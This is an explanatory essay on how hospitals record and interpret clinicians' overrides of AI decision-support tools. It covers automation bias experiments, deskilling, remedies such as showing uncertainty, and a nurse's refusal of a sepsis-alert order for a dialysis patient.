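A clinic that wants to review fewer alerts needs to know what its reviews achieve. The easiest evidence to collect is how often clinicians reject the tool's advice, which varies widely. Doctors accepted 752 of 760 insulin doses in the Shanghai trial, whereas *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. This variation reflects both the quality of the advice and what each system counts as an override.

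### How software records an override

Suppose a tool suggests a higher diuretic dose for Ruth, the invented patient with heart failure. Her doctor can dismiss the suggestion, defer it until the next visit, change it to a smaller increase, or ignore it.

When a doctor dismisses a recommendation, the log records it, often with a reason. If she defers it, the system may count that as an override, a separate category or no response. If she increases a dose by less than recommended, a system that checks whether treatment changed will count an acceptance, while one that checks for the exact dose will count an override. If she ignores the recommendation, the log records nothing unless the software requires a response, so a missing response can mean that she disagreed or that she never saw it. For example, clinicians left 11% of the TREWS sepsis alerts without an evaluation, and that figure does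 not show what they thought of those alerts.

Most override research concerns single decisions in acute care, according to *Learning from Disagreement*. In chronic care, the same suggestion may come back at every visit. If Ruth's doctor rejects it in March and accepts it in April, the log will show a 50% override rate, even though the doctor made only one decision, to wait a month.

The definition can change the result even when the cases stay the same. At a large hospital in Seoul, drug alerts in the emergency department appear beside the order and need no response. The log counted an override when the doctor left the order unchanged. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, read the patients' records for 382 of these alerts and found that doctors often removed an order and then entered the same one again. They counted an identical prescription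 within 48 hours as an override too. By the log, doctors had overridden 200 of the 382 alerts (52%), but by the wider definition they had overridden 355 (93%). At least 155 of the 182 orders that the log treated as changed had therefore come back. (The sample came from 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so neither percentage describes the whole department.)

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studies AI Consult, a tool that gives red, yellow or green ratings during a patient's visit. The researchers counted visits in which a rating was still red at the end, a measure that does not depend on clicks. They also found that clinicians with the tool learned to avoid common mistakes before any warning appeared. This learning makes override rates harder to interpret. The warnings that remain may be the more debatable ones, so clinicians could override a larger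 share of them while giving better care.

### What doctors accepted and rejected

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed record of overrides in a chronic condition, from a trial in 15 American primary care clinics. The alert was for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. It appeared when the doctor opened the patient's record and offered ready-made orders for a blood test and for starting a blood pressure drug or raising its dose. The doctor had to accept the alert, defer it or give a reason for overriding it before continuing.

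The alert fired 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 742 times (59.6%) and deferred it 182 times (14.6%). In 650 of the overrides, they chose a reason that put off the decision: they would repeat the blood pressure measurement (283), review the chart (188) or discuss it with the patient (179). In another 11, they said they would order a different dose, and in 81 they chose "other". Some typed comments gave information that the software lacked or had not used, such as good readings at home or a past allergic reaction to the drug. One doctor complained that the alert came too early, before they had met the patient.

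Samal and colleagues conclude that doctors had read the advice and had sensible reasons to wait. That fits many of the comments, but a doctor in a hurry could also have picked "will review chart" to get past the screen quickly. Deferring was even easier because it required no reason. In 18 cases, the doctor deferred again at a later visit.

Accepting the alert only placed the orders in a basket for the doctor to sign, and doctors signed about a third of them. For ACE inhibitors, a common class of blood pressure drug, they signed 33% of the orders to start treatment but only 12% of those to raise a dose. In four cases, a doctor seems to have signed a drug order by mistake. One was discovered because the patient noticed an unfamiliar drug on a visit summary.

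Doctors who saw the alert still ordered the recommended care more often than doctors in the comparison group (49.9% against 34.6%), and their patients' blood pressure fell further. Many evidently dismissed the alert, thought about it and wrote the order themselves later in the visit. A hospital that looked only at the override rate might have switched off a useful tool.

Acceptance rates also need careful reading, because they depend on what is counted. MedGuard, a machine-learning tool, checks whether each drug on a prescription matches a diagnosis in the patient's record, and suggests a diagnosis if none does. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a year of its use by 44 doctors in a Taiwanese hospital's outpatient clinics. MedGuard flagged 10,006 of 438,558 prescriptions, and doctors accepted at least one suggestion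 on 5,658 of those, or 56.55%. The acceptance rate for individual suggestions was 46.42% (5,681 of 12,237).

When doctors accepted a MedGuard suggestion, they were usually adding a missing diagnosis. For example, if a doctor prescribed the blood pressure drug amlodipine to a patient with no matching diagnosis, MedGuard could suggest adding high blood pressure to the record. Doctors added that diagnosis in all 92 cases where they accepted an amlodipine suggestion. This made the record more complete but didn't change the patient's treatment. Accepting such a suggestion shows that the original prescription made sense, whereas accepting a new insulin dose changes what the patient receives.

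MedGuard's acceptance rate fell from 72% to 51% during the year. Alert fatigue could explain this, but so could a change in who was using the tool. The number of doctors using it rose from 17 to 44 as more departments joined, and acceptance varied by department, from 0% in rheumatology and surgery to 97% in ophthalmology. Some of the researchers work for MedGuard's developer, which has an interest in how readers interpret these figures.

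SPICE, a digital health platform in Kenya and Ghana, keeps a fuller log. If a patient has been taking the medicine but their glucose has stayed above target for three months without a change in treatment, the software prompts the clinician to decide whether to intensify treatment. It records whether it displayed the prompt and whether the clinician opened, accepted or dismissed it. Such a log could distinguish clinicians who read the advice and disagreed from those who never opened it.

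In *The personalization paradigm*, Kipngeny, Masai and colleagues (2026) report that clinicians intensified treatment for 831 of the 1,415 patients for whom they received a prompt (59%). Among the 1,069 patients with a glucose reading three to six months later, 34% of those with intensified treatment had reached their target, compared with 12% of the others. This suggests that some patients missed a useful change, but it does not show that clinicians were wrong when they chose not to intensify treatment. Kipngeny and colleagues had no data on why clinicians dismissed prompts or whether the clinic had the drugs in stock. Clinicians also intensified treatment for 66% of patients with no formal education but only 37% of those with a college or university education, so the patients with intensified treatment differed from the others in education as well as treatment.

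Lozhkina, Piazza and colleagues (2026), in *Individualized Therapy Optimization for Type 2 Diabetes*, asked doctors directly for their reasons. They showed 12 general practitioners and 12 diabetes specialists the records of 18 patients, in three groups, for whom an AI model's advice departed from treatment guidelines. For the first group, the model recommended replacing one newer diabetes drug with another. The general practitioners were sceptical because of cost and side effects, and the specialists generally agreed. For the second group, it recommended replacing insulin with a tablet. Doctors thought this useful but preferred to reduce the insulin gradually. For the third, it recommended withdrawing insulin. The general practitioners thought stopping insulin was appropriate only in palliative care, and the specialists objected that these patients' glucose was too high.

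Neither the doctor's role nor the patient's insulin dose had a statistically significant link with acceptance, though a study of 24 doctors could easily miss one. It is also unclear whether the doctors should have accepted more of the model's advice. In past records, patients met their glucose and weight targets in 65% of cases (22 of 34) when treatment matched the model's advice and in 54% (20 of 37) when it followed the guidelines, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model was designed only to meet glucose and weight targets, while the doctors also had to consider what the patient could afford and tolerate.

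### Judging whether overrides were right

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. An override rate cannot distinguish a clinician who avoids both errors from one who makes both. Suppose a tool makes one recommendation for each of 100 patients, 90 of the recommendations are right, and two doctors each override 10%. The first overrides the ten wrong ones and makes the right decision each time, so all 100 patients get the right care. The second overrides ten right ones, makes the wrong decision each time, and accepts the ten wrong ones, so only 80 patients get the right care.

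Someone has to judge each case to tell whether an override was right. Park and colleagues had a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse review the 382 alerts in Seoul. The reviewers judged only 28 of them clinically appropriate, and found that doctors had rightly overridden 340 of the other 354. The high override rate was therefore mostly a sign of poor alerts. But doctors also overrode 15 of the 28 appropriate alerts, perhaps because so many inappropriate ones had made overriding a habit.

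*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug interaction alerts in American primary care. Doctors overrode about 60% of them. The researchers picked the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and examined eight overrides from each. Even in this group, 338 of the 496 overrides (68%) were appropriate.

The opposite pattern appeared in LOGIC-2, a trial of insulin software in 1,550 intensive care patients in Belgium and the Netherlands, about 60% of whom had just had heart surgery. In the software group, the program recommended an insulin dose and a time for the next glucose test, and a nurse confirmed or overruled each dose. *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients* (Dubois, Van Herpe and colleagues, 2017) reports that these patients' glucose was in the target range 67% of the time, compared with 47% when nurses chose the doses. Nurses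 rarely overruled the software. They changed the dose by at least one unit an hour 147 times, and Dubois and colleagues considered only 14 of those changes justified.

| Study | Advice | Share overridden | Overrides judged right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Drug alerts in an emergency department | 93% | 96% (340 of 355) |
| *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* | Drug interaction alerts in primary care | About 60% | 68% (338 of 496, from frequent overriders) |
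| Dubois and colleagues | Insulin doses in intensive care | About 2% | 10% (14 of 147 major changes) |

In these three studies, the clinicians who overrode most often were also right most often, probably because they received the worst advice. Even a careless override is usually right when nearly every alert is wrong, but a clinician needs a very good reason to override a system whose recommended doses are nearly always right.

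These judgements are uncertain. In Seoul, the reviewers' agreement about doctors' responses had a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found better agreement (0.79 to 0.97) in the studies it reviewed, but the share of overrides considered appropriate still ranged from 29% to 100%. This share varied by type of alert as well as by hospital. Reviewers approved at least 63% of overrides of allergy alerts in every study, but as few as 27% for some alerts about drug doses in patients with weak kidneys.

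Whether an override is appropriate seems to affect how often patients are harmed. In one intensive care study in that review, there were 16.5 adverse drug events for every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 for every 100 appropriate ones.

### When review improves decisions

The effect of review on accuracy depends on five quantities:

- *a* is the tool's accuracy, the share of its recommendations that are right.
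- *h* is the chance that the clinician overrides a wrong recommendation.
- *f* is the chance that the clinician overrides a right one.
- *r* is the chance that the replacement is right when the recommendation was wrong.
- *w* is the chance that the replacement is wrong when the recommendation was right.

A share 1 − *a* of recommendations is wrong. The clinician overrides a fraction *h* of these, and a fraction *r* of those overrides leads to the right decision, so review corrects (1 − *a*)*hr* of all decisions. By the same steps, it spoils *afw* of them. The difference is the net gain:

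net gain = (1 − *a*)*hr* − *afw*

The last two quantities matter because a doctor who rightly rejects an insulin dose can still choose another bad one. Desman and colleagues found that, after heart surgery, the doses clinicians gave were further from specialists' choices than the GLUCOSE model's were. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a study of ear images, clinicians rejected an AI's diagnosis in 104 cases where they had first disagreed with it, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33. But *w* can be below 1 because several decisions may be acceptable. For example, giving 11 units of insulin instead of 10 is often harmless.

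The table applies the formula to 1,000 recommendations from each of two tools. For both tools, the same invented clinician overrides half of the wrong recommendations (*h* = 0.5) and 5% of the right ones (*f* = 0.05), and *r* and *w* are both 0.8.

| | Tool that is 80% accurate | Tool that is 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 50 |
| Wrong ones overridden | 100 | 25 |
| Decisions corrected | 80 | 20 |
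| Right recommendations | 800 | 950 |
| Right ones overridden | 40 | 47.5 |
| Decisions spoiled | 32 | 38 |
| Net gain per 1,000 | +48 | −18 |
| Net gain as a share | +0.048 | −0.018 |

The clinician is equally skilled in both columns, but her overrides improve the weaker tool's results and worsen the stronger one's, because the stronger tool makes fewer errors for her to correct and gives more right recommendations that she might wrongly override. Her overrides make no net difference when the tool's accuracy, *a*, equals *hr* ÷ (*hr* + *fw*), which is about 91% with these numbers. To improve on the 95% accurate tool, she would have to override fewer than about 2.6% of its right recommendations, roughly half her present rate.

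Lowering *f* can leave the number of errors caught nearly unchanged. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) applied the same accounting to language models that answered competition mathematics questions. One method replaced a model's answer when enough of eight computer programs agreed on a different one. Requiring six programs to agree instead of five reduced the right answers it spoiled from 0.67 per 100 questions to none, while its corrections fell only from 2.81 to 2.59. A hospital might similarly ask for a second opinion before a nurse departs far from an accurate tool's dose, though results from software are a poor guide to how nurses would respond.

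Few hospitals could calculate the formula from their logs alone. Logs record overrides, but they don't distinguish wrong recommendations that clinicians accepted from right ones. To estimate *h*, a hospital must also check a sample of accepted advice or plant wrong advice in an experiment. The Seoul review included both accepted and overridden alerts. Human judgement was indispensable there because the alerts were so poor. Doctors would have been right 28 times if they had followed all 382 alerts, whereas their actual responses were right 353 times.

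The value of *h* also depends on whether the clinician and the tool make the same mistakes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if it does not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. If the software relied on a faulty discharge summary, a nurse who checks its output against that summary will miss the error, but a call to the patient may reveal it.

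### Rare but dangerous errors

The formula counts every error equally, which is a serious weakness in medicine. A clinician who makes several minor decisions worse may still do more good than harm if she stops one fatal dose. She may also notice large errors more often than small ones, since a tenfold overdose stands out more than two extra units. In that case, an average value of *h* would understate how well she protects patients.

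Whether review helps also depends on how harmful the errors are. With the 95% accurate tool, review corrects 20 errors and introduces 38, so it does more good than harm if the average error it corrects is more than 1.9 times as harmful as the average error it introduces. Suppose one of the 20 corrected errors is dangerous and all the other errors, corrected or introduced, are minor. Review is then worthwhile if the dangerous error would do more than 19 times as much harm as a minor one. A severe episode of low glucose could easily be that harmful.

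But clinicians can also make dangerous errors by overriding good advice. The 158 inappropriate overrides in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* included 34 that raised the risk of serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction, and 26 that raised the risk of heart damage.

Penicillin alerts show how a high rate of correct overrides can hide this danger. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (Elkhalifa, Devey and colleagues, 2026) reports that about one in ten hospital patients has a penicillin allergy on record, but that fewer than one in ten of those records reflects a real, clinically significant allergy. A doctor who overrode every penicillin alert would be right more than 90% of the time, but would eventually give the drug to someone with a severe allergy.

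There is little direct evidence on how often reviewers prevent the worst errors. In LOGIC-2, among 777 patients, nurses made two justified major changes to avoid low glucose and 133 unjustified major changes. Dubois and colleagues do not report how much harm the two changes prevented or whether the 133 caused any, so we can't tell which mattered more. Severe low glucose was about equally rare in both groups, affecting seven patients with the software and nine without it.

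*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends that managers track the reasons for overrides and what happens to patients afterwards, instead of relying on a single rate. A hospital with that information could concentrate review where errors are most likely and most harmful. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 recommendations from the 95% accurate tool involve high-risk drugs, and these include 15 of its 50 errors. If the same clinician reviewed only those 100, she would correct six errors and wrongly override three or four correct recommendations. Review would then improve accuracy slightly instead of reducing it, and would correct errors that mattered most. The other 35 errors would reach patients unreviewed, so this approach is safe only if the hospital can tell in advance which recommendations are dangerous.

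## When clinicians follow wrong advice

Hospital logs rarely show how often clinicians notice that a recommendation is wrong, but researchers can measure this by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. At one extreme, specialists largely ignored the software, whether it was right or wrong. At the other, nurses accepted half of its mistakes.

### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Automation bias takes two forms. People make commission errors when they follow wrong advice despite contradictory information, and omission errors when they fail to act because the software gave no prompt (van Zyl, 2026, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*).

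Ruth's doctor would make a commission error by following a suggestion to raise her diuretic dose even though Ruth had just reported feeling faint when she stood up. If Martin were taking a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, a leak at his surgical join could make him seriously ill while his heart rate stayed below the alert limit. A nurse would make an omission error if she noticed that he looked grey and sweaty but carried on with her round because no alert had come.

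Omission errors matter most in monitoring because nothing in the workflow corrects them. A wrong alert usually brings a nurse to the patient, who often turns out to be well, but when an alert is missing, nobody is prompted to check. The absence of an alert is also easy to trust because it is nearly always correct. The ward tool in the earlier example, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, sends no alert on 886 of 1,000 patient-days, and patients deteriorate on only four of those. A nurse would find that the absence of an alert was correct more than 99% of the time, even though the tool missed one event in five.

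The closest measurement of this effect comes from breast screening. Sánchez's review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), describes a study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and its test set contained far more AI errors than a reader would normally see.

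The table shows what would happen if ward staff lost attention to the same degree, assuming that 20 patients deteriorate and staff respond to every correct alert.

| | No tool | Tool with 80% sensitivity | Tool with 20% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with an alert | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| Events without an alert | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Share of those that staff notice unprompted | 71% | 39% | 39% |
| Total events noticed | 14.2 | 17.6 | 10.2 |

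The more sensitive tool still helps. But more patients go unnoticed with the less sensitive one, which is about as sensitive as the alerts at Stanford, than with no tool. With these figures, a tool has to catch more than about 52% of events to make up for the attention staff lose. Ward staff may well lose less attention than the breast screening readers did, because they see and talk to their patients, but the example shows why "staff are still watching" is a weak defence of an insensitive tool.

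Some study designs can hide this harm. In the Stanford comparison, if staff paid less attention to patients just below the threshold because they had received no alert, those patients would do worse and the alert would look more effective than it was. Trials that randomise whole wards, such as the CONCERN trial, avoid this problem because they also count the patients who never triggered an alert.

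### Accepting advice despite doubts

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, studied commission errors in 59 registered nurses and nine physicians from an online panel. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Ten recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one and rated it from 1 to 7 on trust, transparency and how likely they were to act on it. After each response, they learned whether the recommendation was right and won or lost ten points.

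The nurses accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and failed to accept 112 of 680 right ones (16%), including 26 for which no decision was recorded within the time limit. On average, they rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than right ones, so as a group they had some sense of which advice was bad. Many may have been slightly less confident in the wrong advice but still confident enough to accept it, so the ratings don't show that individual nurses knowingly accepted errors. The gap in ratings was smaller on cases they found harder, where clinicians most need to tell good advice from bad.

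The study had no group without AI, so it cannot show how many of these mistakes the advice caused. The software was right only 48% of the time, which is too low for hospital use. Participants had to accept or reject each recommendation without examining a patient or asking a colleague. Most participants were nurses making diagnostic judgements that would often fall to a doctor.

A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, comes closer to isolating the effect of wrong advice. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to question a language model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with serious errors in three of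 the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three altered cases, the loss in those cases averaged about 28 points. But the comparison group had good advice rather than none, so part of the gap comes from the benefit of good advice rather than harm from the errors. Sánchez adds that every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that training did not prevent the problem but cannot show whether training reduced it.

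Clinicians may respond to wrong advice from a colleague much as they do to wrong advice from an AI system. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

### Specialists who kept to their own judgement

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found the opposite problem. They asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. After each rating, the dermatologist saw the AI's rating and could change their own. The dermatologists knew that the AI was about 80% accurate. It was wrong on five of the 24 images.

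When dermatologists began with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer in only 82 of 569 cases (14%). When they began with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they corrected it in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). By being sceptical of the AI, they kept 487 right answers but missed 1,245 possible corrections. Their average accuracy rose by one percentage point, to 65%, while following the AI on every image would have given 79%.

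The scoring probably understates how much the advice influenced the dermatologists. Küper and colleagues counted any rating near the middle of the scale as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from "probably benign" to "unsure" after seeing correct advice was still scored as wrong. Even so, the advice influenced the dermatologists much less than it influenced the nurses. The dermatologists were specialists working in their own field, and they had given an answer before they saw the AI's. Either could explain their resistance, and the study did not separate the two.

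Experience only partly protects clinicians from automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation. One of the best-known medical demonstrations is a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

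### From images and written cases to monitoring

All these experiments used images or written cases, not monitored patients. A nurse can examine Martin, repeat a measurement or ask a colleague to look at him, and a problem she misses at eight o'clock may be obvious by noon. These opportunities should make real care safer than the experiments suggest, if she has time to use them.

Real systems also give wrong advice at different rates from these experiments, in which between 21% and 52% of the advice was wrong. The share of wrong alerts on wards can be even higher, so nurses soon learn to doubt them and probably make few commission errors. Dose recommendations are usually much more accurate. If only one insulin recommendation in 500 is dangerous, a doctor has little reason to be on guard and might miss it more often than the experiments suggest. The findings on commission errors therefore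 apply more to the treatment suggestions in Ruth's care than to Martin's vital-sign alerts.

Studies in more realistic settings suggest the same effect, but they don't establish how large it is on a ward. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a sign of over-reliance among physicians who received suggestions while they were still questioning the patient. Morey, Rayo and Woods, who have studied people working with AI in safety-critical jobs since 2020, warn in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that bad predictions tend to make experts perform worse.

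### Whether skills fade with daily use

Relying on a tool every day might also weaken the skills that a clinician needs to catch its mistakes. The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the video as the doctor examines the bowel. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues that looked only at colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before and after the centres introduced it.

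Before the change, the 19 endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). This fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance.

Sánchez calls this an early signal that AI erodes skill, which is a fairer reading than Van Zyl's, which treats it as a real-world demonstration. The study had no comparison centres. After the centres introduced AI, the patients examined without it may have differed from earlier patients in ways that adjustment could not remove. Three months is also too short to show a lasting loss of skill, and the endoscopists may have become less attentive rather than less skilled.

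*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a prospective Norwegian trial of whether AI improves or erodes doctors' skills, which included doctors with different levels of experience. Doctors may also learn from AI, as the primary care clinicians who used AI Consult may have. One plausible difference is that AI Consult comments on what clinicians have already done, which gives them practice with feedback, whereas colonoscopy software may point to a growth before the doctor has found it.

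Trainees may face a greater risk than experienced staff. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, use the term "never-skilling" for trainees who rely on AI before learning to reason through a case themselves. They argue for this concern but do not measure the risk.

On a ward, the skill most at risk is noticing that a patient looks unwell. If nurses lost it, software such as CONCERN could also work less well, because it relies on signs of nurses' worry. If nurses began to check patients less because the icon was green, the model would lose that signal. A hospital could monitor for loss of this skill by regularly having nurses assess a set of patients without the tool, much as Sánchez proposes auditing clinicians' unassisted performance.

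### Remedies and what they cost in time

Showing clinicians the AI's uncertainty has the most direct trial support of the common remedies. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations either alone or with the model's accuracy on benchmark tests and an accuracy rating for each case. The rating was an average of ratings from three different language models, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Physicians who saw the added information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) than those who saw the recommendations alone.

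The trial tested the two additions together, so it cannot show which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely, since only it pointed to particular cases. It might work less well outside an experiment. Other models can often spot an error that a researcher has inserted, but when an error arises naturally, models trained on similar data may share it and rate it green. Reading a colour takes a second or two. The extra checking after red lights takes more time, and how much depends on how often they appear.

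Having clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the AI's is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with seventy American physicians, who worked through up to six written cases in an hour using a version of GPT-4 designed to compare its reasoning with theirs. One group could see the AI's analysis from the start. The other group first wrote down their answers using ordinary reference sources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise.

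| | AI's analysis first | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 85% | 82% (75% before seeing the AI's analysis) |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Average time, leaving out six physicians who did not follow the instructions | 631 seconds | 723 seconds |

The difference in final scores could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

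Everett and colleagues did not plant any wrong advice, so this result does not show that having clinicians answer before they see the AI's advice fails to protect them from its errors. The AI alone scored 87%, so physicians' scores tended to rise when they moved closer to its answers. Writing an answer first should be more valuable when the tool is less accurate than the clinician, or when its rare errors are dangerous. Among physicians who answered first, seeing the AI's analysis improved these important decisions in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

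The order also affected the software. In a sample of cases, the AI listed all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them first and 3% when it had not. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore have the software produce its answer before it receives the clinician's.

Writing an answer first added 57 to 92 seconds per case, though the 57-second increase was not statistically significant. In the hypothetical clinic with 230 alerts a week and 20 nurse hours to review them, the same delay would add about four to six hours of work a week. A short note such as "probably missed her tablets" would take less time than a full diagnosis. To prevent omission errors, a nurse would have to record how worried she was about every patient, including those with no alert, before looking at the score. Liu and colleagues describe a similar method for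 supervising trainees, DEFT-AI, in which trainees state their own reasoning before they see the AI's.

Explanations are a less dependable safeguard. Liu and colleagues conclude in their review that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. One reason, according to Sánchez, is that many explanations are approximations calculated after the prediction, and two methods can explain the same prediction in contradictory ways. Radiologists who worked with a language model did best when it set out its reasoning step by step, and were more likely to follow a wrong answer when it gave a list of possible diagnoses. Each explanation also takes time to read and check. An explanation attached to an alert cannot help with the omission errors that matter most in monitoring, because it appears only when there is an alert.

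Practice cases with planted errors could teach clinicians to recognize bad recommendations. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a related pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's limitations and then used a web application with an AI chatbot. The study by Choudhury and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that brief practice is enough. Participants learned after every case whether they had been right, yet they accepted 41% of the first wrong recommendations (28 of 68) and 51% of the later ones. The later cases may have been more difficult, but 21 rounds of feedback did not make participants reliable at spotting errors.

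Training can also take a lot of staff time. A 20-hour course for 40 nurses takes 800 hours. Planting one error among every 50 real proposals would add only about 2% to the number of reviews and would let the hospital estimate what share of errors its clinicians catch. The hospital would need a safeguard that stops each false dose before it reaches a patient. A precise estimate would also take time, because if clinicians caught ten of the first 20 planted errors, their true success rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

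An AI tool can abstain, making no recommendation when its estimate is too uncertain. This withholds right advice as well as wrong, so it helps only if clinicians make better decisions in those cases without it. Suppose a doctor makes the right decision in 70 of 100 such cases when she sees the tool's recommendations. If she would be right in 75 without them, abstaining prevents five errors, but if she would be right in 65, it adds five. She also has to work through each of these cases from the beginning, and they are likely to take longer than most.

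Monitoring software must make it clear when it is not making a prediction, because a nurse on a ward could easily take the lack of one to mean that nothing is wrong. If Martin's patch comes loose and the software can no longer estimate his risk, it should send his nurse a message that it has stopped monitoring him, so that she knows to check him herself.

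## Whether hospital staff are able to overrule the tool

A nurse who recognises a wrong recommendation still has to be able to act on her judgement. Clinicians' right to make the final decision, which hospitals usually cite when their AI tools are criticised, does not guarantee that she can. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so.

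*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four things, taken from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, that a person needs to oversee software effectively: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which fatigue can weaken) and the motivation to do the job properly.

Suppose Martin, the invented patient recovering from bowel surgery, has a low risk score but looks ill to his nurse. She needs time to examine him and a way to see the readings behind the score. She also needs training in what the software measures, or she may not realise that it has no information about his grey skin. She usually cannot order a scan, so she needs a doctor who will come when she calls. She also needs to know that she won't be blamed for waking the surgeon at night if Martin turns out to be fine.

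People can lose motivation to oversee an AI system even when they have the power to intervene. Faas and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They wanted a clearer role and a way to contribute usefully. A nurse who has to approve a long queue of routine dose changes might react the same way.

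A law can protect a clinician's right to disagree with an AI tool without protecting the clinician who does so. In 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a bill that leaves professional judgement with the clinician when AI is involved in care. He vetoed another on protection for clinicians who override such tools, according to Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). A union contract or general employment law may still protect a nurse who overrides a tool, but she may not know that when she has to decide.

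### A sepsis alert for a dialysis patient

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a nurse who nearly lost a disagreement with his hospital's software. Adam Hart, who has worked at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, for 14 years, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While he was still listening to the ambulance report, the software flagged possible sepsis. Following protocol, the charge nurse told him to take the woman to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

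Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were not working properly, so he warned that a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding as much fluid.

It was hard for Hart to object because the alert reached him as an order from the nurse in charge, and he had to refuse it in an emergency, when any delay can look dangerous. He also had no other treatment to offer, because he could not prescribe dopamine himself.

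He succeeded partly because he had examined the patient and could point to a visible catheter. His experience probably helped him hold his position. But he also needed a doctor with the authority to choose another treatment, and one happened to be within earshot. A newly qualified nurse with no doctor nearby might have given the fluids.

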